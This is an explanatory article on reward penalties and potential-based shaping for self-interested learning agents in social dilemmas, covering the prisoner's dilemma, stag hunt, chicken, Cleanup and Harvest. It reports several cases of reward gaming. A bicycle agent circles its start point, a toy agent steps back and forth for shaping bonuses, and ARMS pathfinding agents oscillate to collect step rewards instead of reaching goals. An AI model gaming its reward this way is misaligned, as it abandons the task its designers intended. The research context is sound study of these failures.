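# Reward penalties for self-interested learning agents in mixed-motive games

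## Mixed-motive games, learning agents and added penalties

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A reward penalty is a deduction from that number whenever a stated condition holds, such as when the agent takes the last fish from a pond. With a single agent, the effects of a penalty are fairly easy to trace because nothing else in the environment is learning. When several agents learn side by side, penalising one changes its behaviour, and this changes which actions earn the others the most reward. Their new behaviour may in turn change which actions earn the first agent the most reward.

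Researchers study reward penalties for self-interested learning agents mostly in mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two drivers who meet at a one-lane bridge both lose if they crash, but each does better by crossing first. The agents are "self-interested" only in the sense that each agent's learning rule raises that agent's own reward and ignores everyone else's.

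### Markov games and equilibria

The usual model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which has many players and many states. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, build it from two simpler models: the Markov decision process, which has one player and many states, and the matrix game, which has many players and one state. At each step of a Markov game, all the agents choose their actions at the same time. The current state and the joint action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. In many versions, an agent observes only part of the state, such as the grid squares around it.

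A policy is a rule that gives, for each observation, the probability of each action. If every agent follows some policy, and π stands for the whole collection, then agent *i* can expect the discounted return

$$V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,2} + \cdots\right]$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the agent's reward at step *t*, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ the average over everything that chance may bring when the agents follow π, and γ a discount factor, usually a little below 1. With γ at 0.99, the default that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, gave their agents, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of the same reward now.

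Game theory supplies the rest of the vocabulary. A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so that for every agent *i* and every alternative policy $\pi_i$,

$$V_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*)$$

where $\pi_{-i}^*$ stands for the equilibrium policies of everyone except *i*. No agent gains by changing alone. Nothing in the definition makes an equilibrium good for the players, and a game may have several. A dominant strategy meets a stronger test, since it is a best response whatever the others do.

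### The prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player matrix game in which each player either cooperates or defects. The first number in each cell of the table is the row player's reward.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These four payoffs are common in the learning literature, and *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) uses the same ones for its two learners. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3, so defection gains 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0, so defection gains 1. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, the expected gain is 1 + *p*, which is positive for every *p*. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, and the only Nash equilibrium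 is mutual defection, which gives each player 1 instead of the 3 they would each earn if both cooperated.

That gap between what individual incentives produce and what mutual cooperation would yield makes the game a social dilemma. Leibo and colleagues state the general conditions using four rewards: *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting against a cooperator and *S* for cooperating against a defector. Mutual cooperation must give a higher reward than mutual defection (*R* > *P*), cooperating alone (*R* > *S*), and the average of cooperating alone and defecting alone (2*R* > *T* + *S*). Players must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed, fear or both. Defection gives a higher reward than cooperation against a cooperator in the case of greed (*T* > *R*) and against a defector in the case of fear (*P* > *S*), and both hold in the prisoner's dilemma.

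In Chicken, the game at the one-lane bridge, greed is the only motive to defect. Here "defect" means driving on and "cooperate" means giving way. In stag hunt, two players can hunt a stag together for the highest reward, or each can settle for a smaller, safe meal. A player who hunts the stag alone gets the worst result, so the only motive to defect is fear. The payoffs below for both games come from Leibo and colleagues. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) lists the equilibria in which neither player randomises.

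| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (*R*) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Lone cooperator (*S*) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lone defector (*T*) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Both defect (*P*) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best response to a cooperator | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Best response to a defector | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Equilibria | Both defect | One defects, one cooperates | Both cooperate, or both defect |

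In chicken and stag hunt neither action dominates, so a player's best response depends on how likely the other player is to cooperate. With these payoffs, the threshold happens to be one-half in both games. If the other player is more likely to cooperate than defect, the best response is to cooperate in stag hunt and defect in chicken. If the other player is more likely to defect, the best responses are reversed.

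### Cleanup and Harvest

A matrix game treats cooperation as a single act. Leibo and colleagues objected that in real dilemmas cooperation takes time, comes in degrees, and describes a whole policy rather than one move. They therefore defined a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game with policies labelled cooperative or defecting, whose long-run returns satisfy the inequalities above. In practice, researchers test for this by training policies of both kinds, playing them against each other and measuring the returns, so the result depends somewhat on which policies they label cooperative.

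Two grid games of this type appear throughout the research on penalties. In both, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Hughes and colleagues built their versions with five agents.

Cleanup is a public goods problem, in which somebody must make a personal sacrifice to provide something everyone shares. Apples grow in an orchard, fed by a river some distance away. At each step a new patch of waste enters the river with probability 0.5, until waste covers 40% of it. No apples grow at that level, and they grow back faster as the river gets cleaner. Each episode starts with waste already at 40%, so nobody earns anything until somebody leaves the orchard and cleans. Cleaning itself earns no reward, and whoever is in the orchard eats the apples that result.

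Harvest is a commons problem, in which agents must hold back to avoid depleting a shared resource. Apples regrow only near other apples. In Hughes and colleagues' version, an empty spot regrows an apple with probability 0.05 per step if at least three apples lie within two squares, 0.02 if there are two, 0.005 if there is one, and zero if there are none. A spot in a dense patch therefore refills in about 20 steps on average, and a spot beside a single apple in about 200. An agent that strips a patch bare gets all the apples at once, but the whole group permanently loses the patch.

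Hughes and colleagues also gave every agent a fining beam. Hitting another agent with it costs the user 1 and the target 50.

Later versions change some details, but the incentives have been fairly stable. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, use seven agents and note that, in the default Cleanup, pollution builds up faster than one agent can remove it. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), agents must first discover which tools clear which kinds of waste. The incentives do differ between the two games. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a suite of fast implementations, compared the returns of cooperating and defecting policies. They found greed in Cleanup, where once at least three agents keep the river clean, another does better by staying with the apples. They found fear in the open version of Harvest, because a single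 defector that takes the last apple of each patch severely reduces everyone else's returns. Agents they trained on individual reward alone collected essentially nothing in Cleanup.

### How an independent learner updates

Most of these experiments use independent learners, each of which optimises its own policy as though its surroundings, including the other agents, followed fixed rules. Leibo and colleagues used Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate *Q* of the return from each action in each situation.

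1. The agent observes its situation and takes the action with the highest estimate. Now and then it acts at random instead, so that it keeps trying the alternatives.
2. It receives its own reward and observes the new situation.
3. It forms a target, which is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation.
4. It moves the old estimate a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way towards the target.

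In symbols, with *s* for the situation, *a* for the action taken, *s′* for the new situation and $y_i$ for the target,

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(s',b), \qquad Q_i^{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\,y_i$$

This rule does not include any other agent's reward or policy. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, there is no next situation to count. Suppose a learner's α is 0.1 and its estimate for defection is 2. If it and its partner both defect, it receives 1, and its new estimate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9.

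The other agents still affect the learner, because they help produce the rewards it averages. Suppose the partner starts out cooperating nine times in ten, so that cooperation earns the learner 2.7 on average and defection 4.6. The partner is also learning, finds that defection earns more reward, and gradually comes to cooperate only one time in ten. Cooperation now earns the learner 0.3 on average and defection 1.4. If the learner defected throughout, its average reward has fallen by more than two thirds without any change in its behavior. This is called non-stationarity, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats it as the main difference between learning alone and learning among others.

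In the prisoner's dilemma, drift in the partner's cooperation rate changes the expected payoffs of the two actions but not their ranking, because defection always has the higher payoff. In chicken and stag hunt, the drift can reverse the ranking. A stag hunter whose partner starts cooperating less than half the time should switch to hunting hare, the safe option, which gives the partner even less reason to hunt stag.

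The proofs that single-agent methods converge assume a stationary environment, so they do not apply when several agents are learning at once. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that independent learners may fail to converge outside a few special settings, though they sometimes perform acceptably in practice. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) describes an idealised learner that, at any given moment, moves towards the best response to the game combined with its opponent's current strategy. Real learners do this slowly and from noisy samples, while the best response itself changes.

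### The shaped reward and where penalties come from

A penalty enters this process at one point only, the reward $r_i$. Call the reward that the environment gives before anything is added the original reward. The shaped reward, which the agent actually learns to maximise, is then

$$r_i' = r_i - w\,p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the size of the penalty at that step (zero when the condition does not hold) and *w* is a weight that sets how heavily it counts. The penalty term is the whole deduction, $-w\,p_i$. The learner has no separate channel for it. It receives a lower number after some actions than it otherwise would, and it can learn from the difference only if it tries those actions during training. Researchers therefore usually judge a penalty by the original reward that the group collects, since the shaped reward mixes what the agents achieved with what they paid in fines.

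Some penalties come from a designer outside the game, who may fix a charge in advance or let a central program set it. In *LOPT* (2023), a "tax planner" learns a tax or allowance for each agent, so that each agent's reward reflects how its conduct affects the others. The agents do not help set these taxes or allowances.

Others take the form of a preference inside the agent's own reward function. Here the charge depends on how the agent fares relative to its fellows, whatever it did to get there. Hughes and colleagues deduct reward when an agent earns more or less than the others. One of the methods in *SocialJax* uses

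$$U_i = r_i - w\,\lvert\theta^{\text{target}} - \theta\rvert$$

where θ is an angle computed from the ratio between the others' average reward and the agent's own. Equal rewards give 45 degrees, and an agent with that target loses reward for straying in either direction. Someone has to write this preference, of course, so a designer is still involved. The practical difference is that the agent needs information about what others earn, which a charge on a specific act does not require.

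The remaining source is the other agents. A peer sanction is a penalty that one agent in the game imposes on another, and it generally costs the punisher something too. In Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, agent *i* learns from

$$r_i^{\text{tot}} = r_i - \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}\,c - \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ji}\,\delta$$

The first sum is the reward *i* gives up to punish others, at *c* per unit of punishment. The second is the reward *i* loses when others punish it, at a fine of δ per unit. The weights $w_{ij}$ now depend on how agents respond to one another, so the size of the penalty changes during training, unlike a fixed charge set by the designer. The fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest is also a peer sanction, but the environment delivers the fine, and the original reward already includes it.

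### Two meanings of "preserving behaviour"

People who add penalties often want to preserve something, but this can refer to two different aims. One is to keep the game's equilibria unchanged. Lu and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping, one family of additions to the reward, guarantees that the shaped game has the same Nash equilibria as the original. The other aim is to secure the behaviour the designer wants. Willis and colleagues call a social dilemma "resolved" when all agents prefer to cooperate, and they change rewards to move the agents out of a selfish equilibrium.

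In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an added reward or penalty cannot both preserve the equilibria and produce mutual cooperation, because the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Suppose each player loses 3 for defecting. Against a cooperator, defection then earns 2 and cooperation earns 3. Against a defector, defection earns −2 and cooperation earns 0. Cooperation is now the dominant strategy, as the designer wanted, and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

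In stag hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so a designer can leave the set of equilibria unchanged and work on equilibrium selection, which concerns which equilibrium the agents reach by learning. In chicken, the original equilibria are enough if the designer only needs one driver to give way. Mutual cooperation is not among them, so a designer who wants it has to change the set.

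When the same two players play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, reciprocal strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, can sustain cooperation that a single round cannot. An added reward term that preserves the game's equilibria would leave those cooperative outcomes available, but learning agents often fail to reach them. According to *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), several empirical studies found that learners in the repeated game tend to end up not cooperating. In that paper's own model, differences in how fast individual agents learn can determine whether a population settles into unconditional defection or into stable, nearly optimal cooperation, with no change to anyone's reward.

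## The case for penalties that leave every equilibrium unchanged

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. In Lu and colleagues' example of a simulated football match, a player receives no reward until somebody scores, and then has to work out which of many earlier moves helped. Designers therefore add smaller rewards and penalties along the way, a practice called reward shaping. One view is that shaping should make learning faster and change nothing else. On this view, the original reward defines the problem, so an added term that changes the solution creates a different problem.

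This can easily happen by accident. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the mistake with a simple numerical example. An agent moves along a row of positions, receiving a reward of −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. Without discounting, it collects more reward by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

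The designer can fix this by also adding a penalty of 3 for every backward move. Stepping forward and back then reduces the agent's reward by 2 in total, as it did before the designer added anything.

### Why the added terms cancel

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this remedy into a general rule in 1999. The designer assigns a number Φ(*s*), called a potential, to every state, with low numbers for states the agent should avoid. Each move from state *s* to state *s′* then earns the additional amount

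$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the agent's discount factor. This is potential-based shaping. Along a path through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ the discounted additions are

$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \gamma\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\bigr] + \gamma^2\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\bigr] + \cdots$$

Every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs, so the sum collapses like a telescope. After *n* steps all that remains is $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first of these shrinks to nothing as the path goes on, which leaves −Φ(*s*₀). That amount depends only on where the agent started, and nothing the agent does afterwards can change it. The value of any policy π from state *s* is therefore

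$$V'_{\pi}(s) = V_{\pi}(s) - \Phi(s)$$

Since every policy gains or loses the same amount, the best policy stays the best. Klassen points out that this also preserves near-optimal policies. For example, a policy that fell short of the best by 2 still falls short by 2.

The proof holds for any potential, but some help more than others. The ideal choice is the value of each state under the best policy, because the agent can then judge an action from its immediate shaped reward alone. A designer who knew those values would have little need to train the agent, so in practice designers use a rough estimate, such as one based on the distance left to a goal.

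### The theorem for several agents

Lu and colleagues proved a two-part theorem that extends the result to general-sum stochastic games, which are Markov games whose players' rewards need not sum to zero. Each agent *i* may have its own potential $\Phi_i$.

The first half is sufficiency. If every agent's added term is potential-based, the shaped game has the same Nash equilibria as the original. The proof subtracts $\Phi_i(s)$ from both sides of the inequality that defines an equilibrium, which leaves it true, and then shows that the two sides are now agent *i*'s values in the shaped game. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko published a separate proof of this half in the same year.

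The potential-based form is also necessary. If the added terms do not have this form, then for some transition rule and original rewards, an equilibrium of the shaped game is not an equilibrium of the original. The proof constructs such a game from three states. Player 1 can go from the first state straight to the third, where the game stays, or take a detour through the second, and the other players' actions make no difference. A potential-based term adds the same discounted total on both routes, because they share a start and an end. Suppose some other term adds 4 more on the detour, and the original reward is 2 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. The detour is then better by 2 in the shaped game, even though it is worse by 2 in the original.

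This second half still allows a penalty that is not potential-based to leave the equilibria of a particular game unchanged. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, a player gains 1 or 2 by defecting. A fine of 0.5 for each defection is not potential-based, but defection remains dominant and mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. However, a designer has to know the payoffs to be sure of that. Potential-based shaping is attractive because it leaves the equilibria unchanged even when the designer knows neither the equilibria nor the payoffs.

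The theorem also concerns terms that depend only on the old state and the new one. In a one-shot game, a penalty that depends only on what the other players do also leaves every equilibrium unchanged. If the designer fines one player 3 whenever the other defects, the first player still gains 1 or 2 by defecting, because nothing it does affects the fine. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves a version of this for games in which all players share one payoff. The argument does not extend to Markov games in general, where an agent's action now may influence what the others do later, and therefore the agent's own later penalties.

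### A fine with a refund

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with a discount factor of 0.9, and the state records whether each agent defected in the last round. The designer sets an agent's potential to −10 if it defected in that round and to 0 otherwise.

An agent that defects enters the low state and receives 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9. If it cooperates in the next round, it leaves that state and receives 0.9 × 0 − (−10) = +10. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per round, so the penalty and the later reward sum to −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0.

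An agent that defects again stays in the low state and receives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = +1. The +10 offsets the penalty for the previous defection, and the −9 is the penalty for the new one. The discounted sum is still zero however long the agent stays in the low state.

| What the agent does | Added terms, round by round | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates throughout | 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
| Defects once, then cooperates | −9, +10, 0, … | −9 + 9 = 0 |
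| Defects twice, then cooperates | −9, +1, +10, 0, … | −9 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 0 |
| Defects forever | −9, +1, +1, +1, … | −9 + 9 = 0 |

Without the refund, each defection reduces the agent's reward by 9. Against a partner that always defects, defecting now earns −8 per round instead of 1, while cooperating still earns 0. Mutual defection is therefore no longer an equilibrium, which is what designers who favour large fines want. The penalty is the same size with or without the refund, so the change in incentive comes entirely from removing the refund.

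A larger potential does not help, because the penalty is still added back a round later. A potential of −1,000 would subtract 900 from the agent's reward when it defects and add back 1,000 in the next round, and the agent would still gain 1 or 2 by defecting. Mutual defection in every round is an equilibrium of the repeated game, just as mutual defection is in a single round, so a penalty that preserves all equilibria has to preserve it.

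If the game has only one state, the penalty cannot even delay the agent's gain from defecting. There is no separate state for having defected, so the old and new states are always the same and the added term is γΦ − Φ. With a potential of −10 and γ = 0.9, this adds 1 to the reward in every round whatever anybody does, so it favours no action over another.

### When the refund does not arrive

The penalty cancels out only if the episode lasts long enough for the agent to receive the later reward that offsets it. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) explain that when an episode stops after *N* steps, the agent's return changes by $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$, and the agent's own actions affect the final state $s_N$. In the example above, an agent that defects in the last round loses 9 and never receives the offsetting 10, so the designer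 has unintentionally deterred defection in that round.

Lu and colleagues avoid this by requiring a potential of zero in every terminal state. For episodes that end because time runs out, Forbes and colleagues credit Marek Grzes with the equivalent fix in 2017, treating the potential as zero at the last step, whatever state the agent is in. A defection in the last round then brings no penalty, so no later reward is needed to cancel it.

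The designer must also use the same discount factor as the learner. *SAT-MARL* (2020) computes its added terms with a factor of 1, while its agents learn with 0.95 in most experiments. With a potential of −10, this mismatch would subtract 10 for a defection and add 10 back a round later, which the agent values at 9.5, so each defection would carry a net penalty of 0.5. That is too little to change the equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. A potential of −30 would leave a net penalty of 1.5, enough to make cooperation the best response to a partner that always defects. *SAT-MARL* reports that the mismatch made a negligible difference in its own tests, but the example shows that the effect depends on the size of the potential and the payoff differences in the game.

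### A penalty as a first guess

The added terms can affect learning even though they always sum to zero or to a constant. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2011) shows that in Q-learning, the update rule of the previous section, they have the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates. Given the same experiences, a learner that receives the potential-based term makes the same updates as one that receives only the original reward but starts with Φ(*s*) added to all its estimates for each state *s*.

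In the running example, both learners have a learning rate of 0.1. The shaped learner starts with every estimate at 0, while the unshaped one starts with estimates of −10 in the state "I have just defected" and 0 in every other state. Each then defects against a cooperator and receives 5.

1. The shaped learner's target is 5 − 9 + 0.9 × 0 = −4. Its estimate for defecting moves from 0 to −0.4.
2. The unshaped learner's target is 5 + 0.9 × (−10) = −4. Its estimate for defecting also moves from 0 to −0.4.
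3. Both now cooperate against a cooperator and receive 3. The shaped learner also gets its refund, so its target is 13 and its estimate rises from 0 to 1.3.
4. The unshaped learner's target is 3, and its estimate rises from −10 to −8.7. Both estimates have gone up by 1.3.

The two learners also act alike if they choose actions based on the differences between estimates in a state. Nearly all the usual methods do this, including always taking the action with the highest estimate, or usually taking it but occasionally choosing at random. Wiewiora therefore recommends that, for an agent that keeps its estimates in a table, designers set the starting estimates rather than change the rewards.

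So a potential-based penalty acts as a pessimistic initial estimate of a state's value. It discourages defection at first, as the estimate of −0.4 after a reward of 5 shows, and then experience overwrites it. Wiewiora wrote about a single agent, but his proof only compares one update with another and doesn't assume that the environment is stationary, so it should also apply to an independent learner among other learners.

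Wiewiora warns that an agent whose value estimates start below their true values may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. If the estimates start high enough and the environment is deterministic, the time is only polynomial. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the ideal potential on a 25-by-25 grid and found that the agent could exploit this potential only if its initial estimates were suitable. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for Wiewiora's equivalence unrealistically strict, since they require both learners to have the same sequence of experiences. In games with several agents, according to *SAT-MARL*, potential-based shaping can make performance better or worse, depending on the scenario and the potential. Potential-based shaping is therefore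 guaranteed to leave equilibria unchanged, but it speeds up learning only if the potential and the initial estimates are well chosen.

### Converting an arbitrary penalty

Designers rarely start with a potential. They usually have a particular penalty in mind, such as a deduction for taking the last fish, and want to make it safe. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a general method for this, called dynamic potential-based advice. The agent learns a second set of estimates from the designer's signal with its sign reversed, and uses the current estimates from that set as the potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that if the second set starts at zero, the agent's best policy cannot change.

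In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found a flaw in the argument. The potential depends on the action as well as the state, and it keeps changing as the agent learns. When the sum telescopes from time *t*, it leaves $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, where $\Phi_t$ is the potential at that moment. This term is zero for the first action but generally nonzero afterwards. Because it differs between actions, it can change which action looks best.

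They tested this on a two-by-two grid, where an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and a bad adviser paid it 1 for every move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, learners using the 2015 method failed to settle on the best route, and more exploration did not help. Behboudian and colleagues corrected the method by adding the current potential back whenever the agent chose an action, and the agent then found the best route. With a good adviser, however, an agent using the corrected method learned more slowly than with no advice at all. When the agent chose, the potential had usually moved further than the values that had shaped its earlier rewards, so the correction biased the choice against the advised action.

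Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and adds the advice directly to the agent's choice of action, with a weight that falls to zero during training. The agent recovered from bad advice on the small grid, and learned faster with good advice on a 20-by-20 grid and when balancing a pole on a cart. Forbes and colleagues object that this protects the best policy only by removing the advice for part of the training. They offer two conversion methods of their own, with proofs for signals that do not depend on the future. They report that the methods kept an agent from settling on a bad policy in two small environments.

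All of these experiments used a single agent. In a social dilemma, even a successful conversion to potential-based form would defeat the purpose of a fine for defection, because the added refund would cancel the fine's intended effect. Conversion is useful when the penalty is a hint about how to do well in the original game, but not when the designer wants the agents to play a different game.

### Rewards that keep the same order

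In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) replace each agent's reward altogether instead of using potentials. They conclude that the replacement must rank trajectories, which are complete records of what happened in an episode, in the same order as the original. Two rewards are order-equivalent if, whenever one gives trajectory A at least as high a return as trajectory B, the other does too.

The proof fixes every policy except agent *i*'s, which leaves *i* with a single-agent problem. If the new reward ranks all the trajectories in that problem in the same order as the old one, the best trajectory and *i*'s best responses stay the same. If this holds for every agent and every choice of the others' policies, the Nash equilibria also stay the same.

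The result requires deterministic transitions and rewards, and the proof also assumes that the others' actions are predictable once their policies are fixed. The stag hunt of the previous section shows why chance matters. Suppose the designer deducts 1.5 from a player who hunts hare while the partner hunts stag. That player's reward falls from 3 to 1.5, which is still between the 1 for both hunting hare and the 4 for both hunting stag. The order of the rewards is unchanged, and it is still an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag or for both to hunt hare.

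But if the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, stag earns 4*p* on average. Hare earned 1 + 2*p* before the penalty and now earns 1 + 0.5*p*, so the threshold above which stag is the best response falls from *p* = 1/2 to *p* = 2/7. The stag hunt also has an equilibrium in which both players hunt stag with this threshold probability, so the penalty moves that equilibrium too. An order-preserving penalty can therefore make the good equilibrium easier to reach, but it changes the full set of equilibria. It cannot make cooperation the best response in the prisoner's dilemma, because preserving the order keeps defection better against either move.

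In practice ARMS only approximates the ordering. It trains a neural network to produce a reward that ranks pairs of short trajectory segments as the original reward does. Abboud and Gal tested it on pathfinding, a cooperative problem with no social dilemma, in which agents repeatedly travel to new goals on a crowded 20-by-20 map without colliding. They gave the original reward only once every 20 steps to make learning harder. With 16 independent learners, agents trained with ARMS accumulated about 2,156 units of the original reward, compared with 1,307 with a potential based on distance and 1,213 with no shaping.

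Despite those totals, agents trained with little exploration hardly ever reached their goals. The environment gave a small reward for each step onto a marked point along the route, and the agents had learned to step back and forth to collect it, much as the bicycle agent rode in circles. More exploration reduced the problem. ARMS aims to reproduce the original reward's ranking, so it can only be as good as that reward.

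### Which equilibrium the agents learn

Preserving the set of equilibria does not determine which one the agents reach. Garrido-Merchán reports that Devlin and Kudenko attached this caveat to their theorem, and he describes shaping as a way to select an equilibrium even when it leaves every equilibrium unchanged.

Wiewiora's result suggests how this can happen. If a potential-based penalty is equivalent to a change in the agents' starting estimates, and those estimates determine which equilibrium the agents reach, then the penalty can determine it too. Suppose a repeated stag hunt has a potential of −10 for having just hunted hare. Early on, each agent experiences the penalty before its estimates reflect the later reward that offsets it, so it hunts stag more often than it otherwise would. If this lasts until both hunt stag more than half the time, stag becomes each agent's best response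 and remains so after the penalty's effect wears off. A potential on the wrong state could push the agents towards hare in the same way.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, provide some evidence that starting points matter this much. They trained pairs of small language model agents to play matrix games over 20 rounds by naming a letter for each move. In one test on the game of chicken, they gave the first player extra information about past play, and in 80% of runs the pair settled on the equilibrium that player preferred. They then changed the letters that stood for the second player's moves but kept the rewards the same. This altered how the second player tended to open, and every run ended in the equilibrium the first player liked least.

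Garcia Segura and colleagues used a stag hunt with the same payoffs as the one above. When two ordinary learners played, nine of ten runs ended with both hunting hare, and the average reward was 1.30 per round. The researchers then replaced one learner with a "shaper" (the name is unrelated to reward shaping). A shaper sees a running count of past outcomes and updates its policy only after several episodes, during which its partner has updated several times. It can therefore learn how its own play changes what its partner learns. All five runs with a shaper ended with both hunting stag, for an average reward of about 3.96 each per round. The rewards, and therefore the equilibria, were the same in both conditions, so the change in how one agent learned led the pair to the better equilibrium instead of the worse one.

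In one experiment, one agent's reward for mutual cooperation in a version of the prisoner's dilemma was raised from 3 to 6, which made cooperation its best response to a cooperator. Its partner still did best by defecting, so mutual defection remained the only equilibrium of a single round, and two ordinary learners still ended up there, earning 1 each. When the agent with the altered reward was a shaper, all runs reached mutual cooperation. The shaper earned 5.88 per round by its altered reward, and its partner earned 2.86. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a shaper had instead exploited its partner, earning 3.96 and leaving it 0.10. The new reward had no visible effect on ordinary learners, but it changed what a shaper taught its partner to do. These are small experiments with one small model, and nobody has shown that larger models or richer games behave the same way.

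Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered giving the shaper the sum of both players' rewards. That made cooperation dominant for the shaper but not for its partner, so the equilibrium moved to one in which the shaper cooperates and the partner exploits it by defecting. If *both* players receive the sum, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán accepts that this may be the right engineering decision, provided designers report it as a change to the problem rather than as a faster way of solving the old one.

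## The case for fines large enough to change the best response

In a prisoner's dilemma, a penalty that leaves every equilibrium unchanged also leaves mutual defection in place. Many people who add penalties to social dilemmas want to change the equilibria, because they see the original game itself as the problem. On this view, the designer should penalize defection enough that a self-interested agent earns more by cooperating. How large the penalty must be depends on the payoffs, how reliably the designer can detect defection, and how the agents learn.

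### The size of the fine

Suppose the designer deducts *p* from a player's reward every time it defects. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used so far, the player's shaped reward is:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 − *p* | 1 − *p* |

Against a defector, cooperating is better when 1 − *p* is below 0, so the fine must exceed 1. Against a cooperator, it is better when 5 − *p* is below 3, so the fine must exceed 2. These thresholds divide fines into three ranges, which are below 1, between 1 and 2, and above 2. The next table includes only equilibria in which neither player randomises. Its last row covers a narrower fine, which applies only when a player defects against a cooperator.

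| Fine | Best response to a cooperator | Best response to a defector | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| Between 1 and 2 | Defect | Cooperate | One defects, one cooperates |
| Above 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Above 2, on lone defectors only | Cooperate | Defect | Both cooperate, or both defect |

A fine between 1 and 2 turns the game into chicken. With a fine of 1.5, a lone defector gets 3.5 and its partner gets 0. The partner still cooperates because defecting too would earn it −0.5. Without a fine, mutual defection gave that partner 1, so a fine that is too small can leave one agent worse off than no fine. Learning can also push the agents towards this outcome. If the partner cooperates with probability *x*, an agent gains 1 + *x* − *p* by defecting instead of cooperating, which at a fine of 1.5 is positive whenever *x* is above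 one-half. An agent that defects more than half the time makes cooperation its partner's best response, and the more the partner cooperates, the more the first agent gains by defecting.

The narrower fine turns the game into a stag hunt, though it may look fairer because it charges an agent only for exploiting a cooperator. Two defectors pay no fine and earn 1 each, and either would drop to 0 by cooperating alone, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium however large the fine is. A larger fine does make cooperation easier to reach, because cooperating is the best response when *x* exceeds 1/(*p* − 1), which is one-half for a fine of 3 and one-tenth for a fine of 11.

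A fine on every defection makes cooperation dominant when it exceeds both *T* − *R*, the gain from defecting against a cooperator (greed), and *P* − *S*, the gain from defecting against a defector (fear). For the chicken and stag hunt payoffs given earlier, any fine above 1 is enough. In a Markov game, the extra discounted fines that a defecting policy incurs must exceed the extra return it earns. This is harder to calculate because, in Harvest for example, the return from stripping a patch of apples depends on what the other agents do for the rest of the episode.

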